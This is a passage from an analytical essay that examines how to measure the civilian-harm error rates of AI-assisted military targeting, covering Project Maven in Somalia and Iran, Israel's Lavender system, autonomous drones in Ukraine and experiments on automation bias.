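Deaths rose threefold, mostly because there were more strikes. Deaths per strike also rose by about a third, because a larger share of strikes were harmful. The number of deaths in each harmful strike hardly changed (about 2.8 before and 2.5 after).

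Even that increase could be due to chance. The standard method for comparing two proportions gives the ratio of 1.5 a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.9, so the true share of harmful strikes could have fallen by 30 percent or nearly tripled. The real range is probably wider, because strikes by the same units on the same area are not independent.

The Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), gives the order of events accurately but encourages readers to infer that AI caused the rise. The article is more careful. According to Bot Mutiny, it names other factors and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. It also says there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is correct, but these data also contain no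 evidence that AI increased harm.

Palantir, which makes the main Maven platform, replied that its technology was "critical" to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but gave no casualty rate. The article included no response from the Pentagon.

### What else changed in Somalia

The most important confounder is the change in the rules. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed the near-certainty requirement there. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Looser rules would probably raise both the number of strikes and the share that harmed civilians, with or without Maven.

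The rules changed about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes about fifteen months under the old rules and nine under the new ones. The "after" period falls entirely under the new rules. The comparison therefore measures part of the effect of the rule change together with any effect the software had.

Harm could rise even if Maven helped. Suppose looser rules alone would have raised the share of harmful strikes from 14 to 28 percent. An observed share of 21 percent would then mean that Maven, or something else that changed, had prevented a quarter of the expected harmful strikes. If looser rules alone would have raised the share only to 16 percent, the same 21 percent would suggest that Maven had increased harm. Nobody knows what the share would have been without Maven, and the before-and-after figures don't show it.

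It isn't clear how many of the later strikes used the software at all. According to Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, the special operators in Somalia at first found Maven useless and disconnected it. They later found that it could sometimes help, though more than half of its detections were wrong. If only a fraction f of strikes used Maven, then

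overall harm rate = (1 − f) × rate without Maven + f × rate with Maven

If Maven had halved a 14 percent harm rate in the strikes where operators used it, but they had used it in only a tenth of strikes, the overall rate would have fallen to 13.3 percent. Nobody could detect a change that small in 153 strikes, whether it was a decrease or an increase.

The source of the data also changed. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. Airwars took over in spring 2019, within the "after" period, and its review found "significantly higher levels of locally reported civilian harm than previously thought" (Airwars, 2020). The review covered the whole campaign since 2007, so it may have raised the counts for both periods. But recent incidents are usually easier to research than old ones, so a change like this can produce an apparent trend.

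Some of the reports behind the Maven comparison must be weak. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 37 incidents since 2007 that the group graded "fair" or "confirmed", with at least 91 civilian deaths. The comparison has at least 104 deaths in about 40 harmful strikes, in only four of those years. Unless Airwars has since revised its grades, the comparison must include incidents that have a single source or a dispute about who attacked. Airwars uses broad criteria so that it doesn't miss covert American strikes. An article on the Somali news site Hiiraan Online argues that this risks attributing other countries' strikes to the United States and giving a false picture of how the campaign developed.

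The number of strikes is harder to account for than the rules or the counting, because Maven may have caused some of the increase. Its purposes include finding more targets and speeding up attacks. If Maven had cut the share of harmful strikes from 14 to 10 percent, and strikes had still risen from 64 to 153, the number of harmful strikes would have gone from 9 to about 15. The claim that machines make fewer errors would still hold, because it concerns the rate, but more civilians in Somalia would have suffered.

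### How to separate the software from the rules

The simplest solution is to record, for each strike, whether software helped find or identify the target. Analysts could then compare aided and unaided strikes in the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets. Commanders might still use the software mainly on difficult cases, so the records would also have to describe the target and its surroundings.

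Without such records, a second country can help if its rules loosened at the same time but it did not receive the software. The estimate is the change in Somalia minus the change in the other country:

effect of software ≈ (after − before, Somalia) − (after − before, other country)

If the share of harmful strikes rose by 7 percentage points in Somalia and by 10 in the other country, the software would appear to have reduced it by 3 points. Statisticians call this method *difference in differences*. It works only if the share would have risen by the same amount in both countries without the software, which is a strong assumption to make about two different wars.

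The military could have made the comparison easier by giving Maven to units in random order, so that units using it could be compared with units still waiting for it. Maven did spread gradually, and by the end of 2018 it was in use at more than 60 sites. But nobody has published strike data by site, and the sites that got it early may have differed from the rest.

Newer figures from Somalia will not help much with this comparison. US Africa Command announced at least 104 air strikes there in the first eleven months of 2026, but it stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*). Outside groups can still count reported deaths, but they can no longer check their counts against an official account.

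### The vehicle at Barisha

The software's contribution is sometimes visible in a single strike. On the night of the October 2019 raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, most American surveillance was focused on his compound. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old farm worker named Barakat was going home from an olive press with two friends. Shabibi writes that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters fired on Barakat's vehicle, killing his friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

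The US military rejected Barakat's claim. After an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. Nobody has reconciled the book's account of the software with the military's rejection of the claim.

If Barakat's account is right, this was a harmful error, but the software correctly detected a vehicle. Someone then had to judge whether the people in it were a threat, and there is no sign in the published account that Maven made that judgment. On a test of detection, the software would have scored better than the human observers that night, even though the vehicle would probably have driven on if nobody had noticed it.

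Better detection can also save people. The 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which killed ten civilians, went ahead without Maven. Google was an early contractor on Maven, and its staff protested against the project. A member of the Maven team later wrote that the civilians would have lived if this resistance had not delayed putting AI on military drone feeds. Nobody had tested the software on the video from that strike, so his claim is unproven. He may be right, since software might have drawn attention to a child the crew had overlooked. Another team member told Manson that "An algorithm would never have taken that shot", referring to a friendly-fire incident he had witnessed in 2011.

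The Barisha and Kabul cases show why the effect of detection software depends on what people do with the detections. An additional detection helps a crew that uses it to spot civilians, but may do harm if the crew is looking for something to attack. The two cases can't be combined to give an error rate.

### Official findings on AI-assisted strikes

Governments have published very little about errors in AI-assisted strikes, even though the use of AI has become routine. The clearest acknowledgement of a death concerns Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq. On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and one strike hit a parked car a few metres from him. Later that month Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to identify targets for the operation. The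 Pentagon later acknowledged killing one civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identified him as al-Rawi.

A spokesperson for the command first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", and then that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. If the second statement is accurate, the first is weak evidence that AI was not used, because an investigation would find no indication of AI if nobody had recorded its use.

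A military that can't say which strikes used AI can't calculate an error rate for them, however carefully it investigates each death. Labelling is clearly possible, since Airwars notes that the US agency then running Maven used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with it. To measure errors, Central Command would have to include that label in its strike log and its casualty assessments. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of those assessments and found that they did not examine the technology used to choose the target.

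The deadliest known case is the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. A UN mission counted 157 dead. According to Moffett, a US inquiry found that targeting data still marked the school as part of a neighbouring military compound, though the two had been separated years earlier. Officials blamed the old data, not the technology.

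Other reports give AI a larger role. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's review, in which officials cited overreliance on AI, flawed intelligence and staff cuts, though Erfan's headline mentions only AI. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026), but the Pentagon had still not published them in late October. The retired general David Petraeus said then that he believed a person had made the final decision, which is an informed opinion rather than a finding.

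The accounts may be compatible, since software and analysts will both repeat the mistake in an outdated record if they rely on it. The comparison depends on whether analysts working at their usual pace would have looked at recent images and noticed a school, and the published evidence isn't enough to tell.

Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in the war in Iran, according to a Reuters report that Hudson cites in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). That leaves hardly any strikes made without the software for comparison. Analysts would have to use earlier wars, and would again face different targets, rules and methods of counting. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its long-term funding, so unaided strikes will probably become even rarer.

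Israel used AI in Gaza to select buildings and people to attack. Humans reportedly checked the output of one system, Lavender, only briefly. According to Airwars, as of March 2026 no country other than the United States had officially acknowledged killing civilians in AI-assisted strikes. The death toll in Gaza would not give an error rate for the software. Israeli intelligence sources said that officers tolerated significant numbers of civilian deaths in a strike on one senior militant, and deaths that commanders expected and accepted are not harmful errors. A high toll could therefore result from poor identification, from a very permissive policy applied to accurately identified targets, or from a combination of poor identification and permissive policy.

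### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

With Maven, a person decides whether to attack. The drones that struck near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia attacked without a human decision, so they are closer to what Arkin had in mind. Those strikes are the first reported cases of fully autonomous drones killing people, but they provide even less data for calculating an error rate.

The Zaporizhzhia attack is the better documented of the two. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the drone looked like a small model aeroplane and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip, and that forensic analysis found no link to an operator. It exploded near the three civilians after failing to clear a building.

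On this account, the software made a flying error rather than mistaking three people for the fuel tanks it was meant to attack. The right human baseline is therefore how often piloted drones crash near civilians on similar missions. Those missions must include electronic jamming, which is a major reason for building drones that need no operator. A pilot with a clear picture might have steered round the building, but could not have done so if the signal had been jammed.

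The drone might have done harm even if it had flown perfectly. It would have reached the petrol station and blown up its fuel tanks, and Moffett thinks treating every fuel canister as a target was probably a war crime. If the operators had foreseen and accepted the deaths of people nearby, the drone could have killed civilians without a recorded error.

The ten drones near Bakhmut flew into one area as a swarm, so they are closer to a single attack than to ten independent ones. There is no public figure for civilians harmed. Because the operators expected everything in the area to die, the attack hardly tested whether the drones could distinguish a soldier from a farmer.

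The missing exposure figure for Zaporizhzhia is how many drones with the same software Russia has launched, including those that hit their targets and those that crashed in empty fields. Russian commanders presumably know this number. But Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that when jamming cuts off a drone, nobody can verify what it detected or attacked, even afterwards. Ukrainian investigators can examine the wreckage and identify the dead, but they don't know how many drones were launched. Calculating an error rate would require both the Russian launch records and the Ukrainian casualty records, and neither side is likely to share its records while the war continues.

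## How people act on a machine's advice

With Maven, as with most automated systems in use, the errors that matter are those of the software and the person combined. Hawley and colleagues reproduce the engineer Thomas Sheridan's scale of automation, which runs from level 1, where the computer gives no help, to level 10, where it acts alone and ignores the operator. They add that few automated systems leave people nothing to do. Patriot's semi-automatic mode, which needs an operator's approval, fits level 5, and its automatic mode, which lets the operator veto an action, fits level 6.

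A fair test of automated weapons needs three groups, or *arms*, that all face the same cases: people alone, the machine alone, and people using the machine. Most armies have chosen the third option, but arguments about these weapons still tend to compare only the first two. An army deciding whether to give crews the machine should compare crews that have it with crews that don't. An army deciding whether to remove the crew should compare the machine alone with crews that use it.

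### Telling a soldier who is a friend

One live-fire experiment comes close to this design. Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, had 12 US military police shoot at pop-up targets 75 to 200 metres away. In each run they saw ten targets in an enemy camouflage pattern and five in a friendly one, each for three or four seconds. They had no aid in some runs, and in others they could press a switch on the rifle to hear "friend" or "unknown" in a headset. One version of this simulated aid recognised all five friendly targets and the other only three, and Kogler told the soldiers which version they had. Tinted goggles imitated poor light, with the darkest close to dusk.

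The soldiers shot at 68 percent of the friendly targets when they wore the darkest goggles and had no aid. With the perfect aid, they shot at none in 180 chances across all light levels. The 60 percent aid also reduced friendly fire in the dark, but it made no statistically significant difference in good light. The soldiers said they relied mainly on their eyes in good light and mainly on the aid in the dark. Neither aid made them miss significantly more enemy targets.

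Kogler did not test the machine alone, but its results can be calculated. With the 60 percent aid, a rifle that fired at every "unknown" target would have shot at all ten enemies and two of the five friends (40 percent). In the dark, a rifle following even this crude rule would have shot at fewer friends than the unaided soldiers did.

Twelve soldiers is a small sample, and none of the targets was a civilian. The lack of civilians matters because the real devices recognize friendly soldiers by a transponder on their helmets. A farmer doesn't wear one, so the device would label him "unknown", as it would an enemy.

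Canadian researchers later studied how far people rely on such aids. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises their project, including an experiment that Wang, Jamieson and Hollands published in 2009. Counting errors doesn't reveal whether a shooter trusted the aid too much or too little, so the researchers used *signal detection theory*. It separates *sensitivity*, how well someone tells enemies from friends, from *response bias*, how readily he shoots. The standard measure of sensitivity is

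sensitivity = z(share of enemies shot) − z(share of friends shot)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A soldier who shoots 90 percent of enemies and 10 percent of friends scores 2.6. So does one who shoots 98 percent of enemies and 30 percent of friends. They tell the two apart equally well, but the second soldier shoots more readily.

How readily a soldier should shoot depends on how serious each kind of error is and on what share of the people he encounters are enemies. In Kogler's runs, with ten enemies and five friends, an "unknown" from the 60 percent aid was an enemy 83 percent of the time. With five enemies and ten friends, it would be an enemy only 56 percent of the time. A soldier who fired at every "unknown" would be relying on the aid much more than its accuracy justified.

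The Canadian researchers compared participants' readiness to shoot with the best possible level. Participants estimated the aid's reliability poorly, and their trust in it depended on those estimates rather than its actual accuracy. When the researchers told them its true reliability, they relied on it about as much as they should have.

### Identifying aircraft with advice

Soldiers in combat may not know how reliable an aid is, or may have only a general impression of AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how such impressions affect people's decisions. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Each person did five practice rounds, then ten timed ones, with 7 or 10 seconds to look. In most rounds, after answering, they received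 a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for people with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But people also deferred to human advisers, and when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, they changed their answers more often for a human analyst than for an algorithm.

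These figures measure reliance rather than error, since changing a wrong answer on good advice is sensible. The participants also had good reason to want help, because they got an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing.

A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex,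 practice scores and attitudes to AI.

Kahn and her co-authors think military education may explain the gap, but say they can't prove it. The cadets had volunteered, were all at an American academy, and took the test three years after the civilians. They also got 77 percent of the practice aircraft right, against 52 percent for the civilians. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, which makes skill a less likely explanation, but they did not randomly assign people to military training.

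The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Their response was reasonable given the description, but the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right.

The study also tested for *algorithm aversion*, which means rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. It reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 percent of trials and civilians in 45 percent, which would make this error far more common than automation bias. However, those figures are not a reliable measure of distrust. About half the advice was correct, so 45 percent of all trials is roughly nine in ten of the trials with correct advice. The totals suggest that the count includes people whose first answer was already correct, so they had nothing to change. The paper itself notes that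 its measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

These experiments also don't show how people treat a machine that is nearly always right, because the advice in them was wrong about half the time. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which the West Point paper cites, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If that holds in the field, crews will be less likely to catch a machine's errors as the machine becomes more accurate.

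### When people and AI do better together

Most experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together come from outside the military. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of them, published between January 2020 and June 2023, and measured differences in standard deviations so that results on different scales could be combined. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

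The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

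The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, but people using it were right 69 percent of the time in one and 90 percent in the other. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

This evidence partly supports automation. If a machine identifies targets better than soldiers do, requiring a soldier's approval may add more errors than it removes. If soldiers are better, the evidence suggests keeping them and giving them the machine. Finding out which applies to a particular weapon requires testing it against both alternatives.

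Results varied widely between experiments, and the participants included students, doctors and online workers, none of them under fire. Accuracy also gives equal weight to shooting a civilian and letting a fighter pass, although the consequences are very different. AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so it probably now outperforms people at more tasks. If human approval still lowers accuracy at tasks where AI outperforms people, it will do so at more of them.

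The type of task mattered too. The losses came from decisions between fixed options, such as whether a review was fake, where people and machines together scored 0.27 below the better of the two alone. In tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, they scored 0.19 above it, though that gain could be due to chance. Deciding whether a vehicle is hostile is a choice between fixed options, while drafting a plan of attack is closer to creating something.

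### Software and human planners in the US Air Force

In 2025 the US Air Force compared human planners with software in a series of exercises called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The second exercise took place in Las Vegas in August. According to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*, the Air Force team developing the service's battle-management system led it, with the Air Force's research laboratory and a combat training squadron.

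Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* describes their accuracy as on par with people's. In one case 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and according to the article, one adjustment would have raised this above 90 percent. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the software made plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but that some would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude said a human would have to check them "for the foreseeable future".

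If 70 percent of 6,000 plans were valid, 1,800 would be faulty, and a person who spent ten seconds on each plan would need almost 17 hours to check them all. In practice, software would probably choose a few plans for a commander to see. The useful error rate would then be the share of faulty plans among those the commander approved.

Nellis Air Force Base reported that in the third exercise, 97 percent of the best program's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 percent of plans by people, who took about 19 minutes. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the battle-management team, said his staff saw no hallucinations (invented facts). Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this with other recent Air Force tests in which planning software made subtle errors.

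Although the gap of 49 percentage points compares the best program with people's overall performance, it is good evidence that software can draft workable plans faster and more reliably than hurried staff. But the Air Force scored the plans itself, and it counted a plan as valid if it could work, even if it would hit the wrong people. Ohlund said the software considered factors including risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and routes, but he did not mention civilians. The published scores cover speed and validity, not civilian harm. They also include no score for people using the software, which is how the Air Force expects to work.

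### The same automation in two services

How people use a machine also depends on the organisation they work in. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes and the Gettysburg. Both systems can identify aircraft and missiles automatically, recommend targets for an operator to engage, or fire unless someone stops them.

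The Army and Navy trained Patriot and Aegis crews to use similar automatic functions differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and training consisted largely of rote drills, which helps explain why crews trusted the system so readily in 2003. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns them that the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment may be faulty.

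The Navy's approach did not prevent errors. In 1988, Aegis had correct data on the Iranian airliner, but the Vincennes crew acted on a mistaken understanding of the situation. The West Point paper describes the crew as rejecting the system's output, which would make this a case of algorithm aversion. The 2024 comparison more cautiously says that they did not seem to recognise the information. That fits the Navy's inquiry better, and the crew may have misread the machine more than distrusted it.

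The manual is also weaker evidence of caution than it first appears. It was written three years after the shootdown, so it can't show what the Vincennes crew had learned. It tells sailors to seek help from other aircraft if there is no IFF reply, but adds that if time is short "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor who followed that advice could distrust the equipment and still shoot down a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

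The comparison gives no error rates, and the two systems do different jobs. Patriot defends against ballistic missiles, which is a good reason for more automation. Still, the comparison shows that an army can't assume its crews will use a system the way another service's crews do, even if the software is almost the same.

### Training and better displays

One reply to the evidence on automation bias is that it describes badly prepared people using badly designed equipment, and that both can improve. The Canadian experiments support this. Telling people how reliable an aid really was corrected how much they relied on it. In another experiment, participants were better at telling friends from enemies when the aid's signal faded as its reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the identification with its reliability instead of showing the two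 separately.

Vaccaro and colleagues, however, found that across their experiments, showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer did not significantly change how well the person and the AI performed together. Both findings can be right. A soldier who knows that an aid fails to recognise a third of friendly troops can act on that fact, but an explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing. The experiments also differed widely, so their average may hide some displays that work well.

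The Patriot missile system provides a test of the reply outside the laboratory. After the standby procedure failed to prevent the F/A-18 shootdown, engineers added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. Hawley writes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that it has the same effect as standby without the drawback. Weapon Safe improved the design, but Hawley's team found that each change to the equipment also changed how crews had to use it, so crews needed more training.

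The team also built a demonstration course in which expert operators coached soldiers through deliberate practice, and Hawley reports good results. Units could later acquire the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which his team considered more important. Better training may well reduce over-reliance, but an army can't claim that benefit until its ordinary crews have had the training.

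Training has to address two errors: accepting the machine's advice when it is wrong and rejecting it when it is right. A course that taught crews only to doubt the machine might stop them from accepting false targets, but might also make them ignore it when it correctly identified an airliner.

Hawley and colleagues warn that people who supervise an automated process lose track of the situation and get out of practice at doing the work themselves. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, far too short for this to happen. Over several years, the loss of skill could make the crew less able to catch the machine's errors. It would also distort a later comparison, because people tested alone would do worse than they did before the machine arrived.

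### What the machine's accuracy leaves out

For a yes-or-no decision in which the machine always gives a recommendation, the crew's error rate is

crew's error rate = m × (1 − c) + (1 − m) × r

where m is the share of the machine's recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of those that the crew catches, and r is the share of right recommendations that the crew wrongly overrules. A test of the machine alone measures only m. Suppose that people working alone make errors in 3.3 percent of decisions, and that an army can buy either of two machines.

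| Invented figures | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the machine alone (m) | 4% | 3% |
| Machine errors the crew catches (c) | 50% | 10% |
| Right recommendations the crew overrules (r) | 1% | 1% |
| Errors by the crew using it | 3.0% | 3.7% |

Machine B is more accurate than machine A and the people, so its maker could truthfully advertise that it beats human judgment. But the crew trusts it and rarely checks its advice, so they make more errors with it than they made with no machine. Machine A is less accurate than people when used alone, but it still improves the crew's performance. An army that already had machine B would reduce errors by removing the crew or by training them to catch more of the machine's mistakes.

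The result for machine B is probably unusual, since people with AI generally did better than people alone in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. But c and r depend on the crew's skill, training, orders and workload, so a manufacturer can't supply those values along with the machine. Hawley recommends testing the crew and equipment together, within the organisation that will use them.

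An exercise could supply all three arms. Some crews would work without the machine and others with it, while the software also processed the same cases with nobody acting on its output. But it is hard to find an exercise whose organisers will allow this. Bryant's project planned a field test but had to drop it because organisers were reluctant to disrupt their training for an experiment. One candidate, Bold Quest Plus, held in Florida in July 2008, offered no direct way to measure the relevant human performance. The forward air controllers, who make key identification decisions, produced no data because they were helping to run the exercise.

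## Accuracy figures, sample sizes and the step from test to combat

Armies seldom test a crew and its machine together, so the evidence is often a score for the machine alone. The score with the gravest known consequences is the 90 percent accuracy rating that Israeli intelligence staff reportedly gave Lavender, a system that helped select people to attack in Gaza, and the army then began to rely on Lavender's lists.

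### Lavender's 90 percent

*‘Lavender’* (2024), Yuval Abraham's report for +972 Magazine, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, the Lavender system learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked, and judged that it had identified their affiliation with Hamas correctly 90 percent of the time. After that, officers could adopt the lists without examining the reasons or the raw intelligence behind a name. At its longest, the list had 37,000 names.

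Checking a random sample was sound practice, and several hundred cases are enough to limit the effect of chance. If Lavender was right about 270 of 300 people sampled, the 95 percent confidence interval (Wilson) runs from about 86 to 93 percent. That sampling error is a smaller source of uncertainty than what the checkers counted as right.

Affiliation with Hamas is a loose standard, because Hamas also governed Gaza. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the system's training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the checkers counted such people as correct identifications, fewer than 90 percent of those in the sample were fighters. Other officers described the remaining 10 percent as people outside Hamas's military wing, so it isn't clear which standard the checkers used.

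The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) reports that Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that developed Lavender, also did the sampling. Its staff knew the intelligence well, but they may have been prone to the same errors as Lavender. Officers said Lavender often made errors when a Hamas member gave his phone to a son or brother. An analyst looking at the same phone records could make the same mistake and count Lavender's error as a success.

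The 90 percent also applied only to the threshold in use when the staff took the sample. Officers said that on days without enough targets they attacked people with lower scores, and that under a broader definition of a Hamas operative, Lavender marked police officers and civil defence workers. Before the war, US and Israeli estimates put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people. For 90 percent of the 37,000 people on the list to be fighters, it would have had to include 33,300 fighters, which is every member of Hamas's military wing plus 3,300 to 8,300 members of Islamic Jihad. The estimates may have been too low, but it seems more likely that the longest list was less accurate than the sample.

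### What a 10 percent error means

With a 10 percent error rate, a list of 37,000 people would include 3,700 marked by mistake. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of deaths, though one senior officer said "we took out thousands of people". If the army attacked 5,000 of the people on the list and the error rate among them was also 10 percent, it attacked 500 people by mistake.

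The number of victims would be larger. Two officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant, who was usually bombed at home. If the man was not a militant, every death in the house resulted from a harmful error. The sample also couldn't detect another error the officers described, in which the army bombed a house after the target had left.

A low error rate per civilian can still produce this many mistakes. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so 3,700 wrong names would be roughly 1 in 600 of those who were not militants. The maker of such a system could truthfully advertise that it clears 99.8 percent of civilians. The total is still large because civilians far outnumber militants, the same base-rate effect as with the Patriot.

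None of the officers gave a human error rate for comparison. One who had used Lavender defended it by saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". This is Arkin's argument, and it has some force, since another source described the army's mood after the Hamas attack of 7 October as vindictive. But in earlier wars, grieving soldiers did not choose such targets. Officers cross-checked the evidence against each person, and according to The Guardian a legal adviser signed off on the decision. That process handled a few dozen senior figures, and Israel didn't routinely track junior members. Without Lavender, the army might have attacked far fewer junior militants in their homes, and so made far fewer errors of this kind.

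The officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. This check could catch an error only if Lavender had marked a woman. Once the officers stopped examining the other names, they also stopped collecting the information that would have shown a fall in accuracy.

Israel's military, the IDF, rejects this account. It says that Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives, and that analysts must verify each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully verify the reports without access to the IDF's systems. If the IDF is right, the 90 percent figure applies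 to a list of leads, and the error rate of the strikes depended on how many wrong leads the analysts removed. The IDF could support its case by publishing that number.

### Maven's scores

Published accuracy figures for Project Maven range from about 80 percent to below 10 percent. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats an early report that, a week into its first combat trials, the software could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. Katrina Manson's book describes worse performance by the early models. Bot Mutiny reports that their accuracy was below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the book, adds that early versions labelled clouds as flying school buses and, in Afghanistan in 2018, mistook trees for people.

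Some of these scores could describe the same software, because "accuracy" can mean different things. *Recall* is the share of real objects that the software finds, and *precision* is the share of its detections that are correct. If a scene contains 100 vehicles, and the software flags 80 of them along with 100 rocks, its recall is 80 percent and its precision is 44 percent. An enthusiast could therefore report a much higher score than a sceptic for the same test. Lavender's 90 percent was a precision score, so it didn't measure how many fighters Lavender missed.

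The most useful published comparison with people comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024. Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to a 2026 article in Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's score fell below 30 percent. Airwars lists snow, dense foliage and decoys among its difficulties. These results contradict what a Maven team member told Manson, as quoted by Kraus: "The machine can't be worse than a human".

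Although the analysts scored higher, the software could be faster. Just before one drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the Maven team ran its software on the same video, the software spotted him in less than a second. An analyst who is right more often may still be too late, and the US military records far more video than its analysts can watch. Since the analysts outperformed the software overall, the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled suggest giving them the software as an aid.

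The 60 and 84 percent figures are old for a fast-moving technology. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says that Maven has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024. In those exercises, about 20 people using it matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. CSIS adds that the software can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but it gives figures only for speed and staffing, not for error rates.

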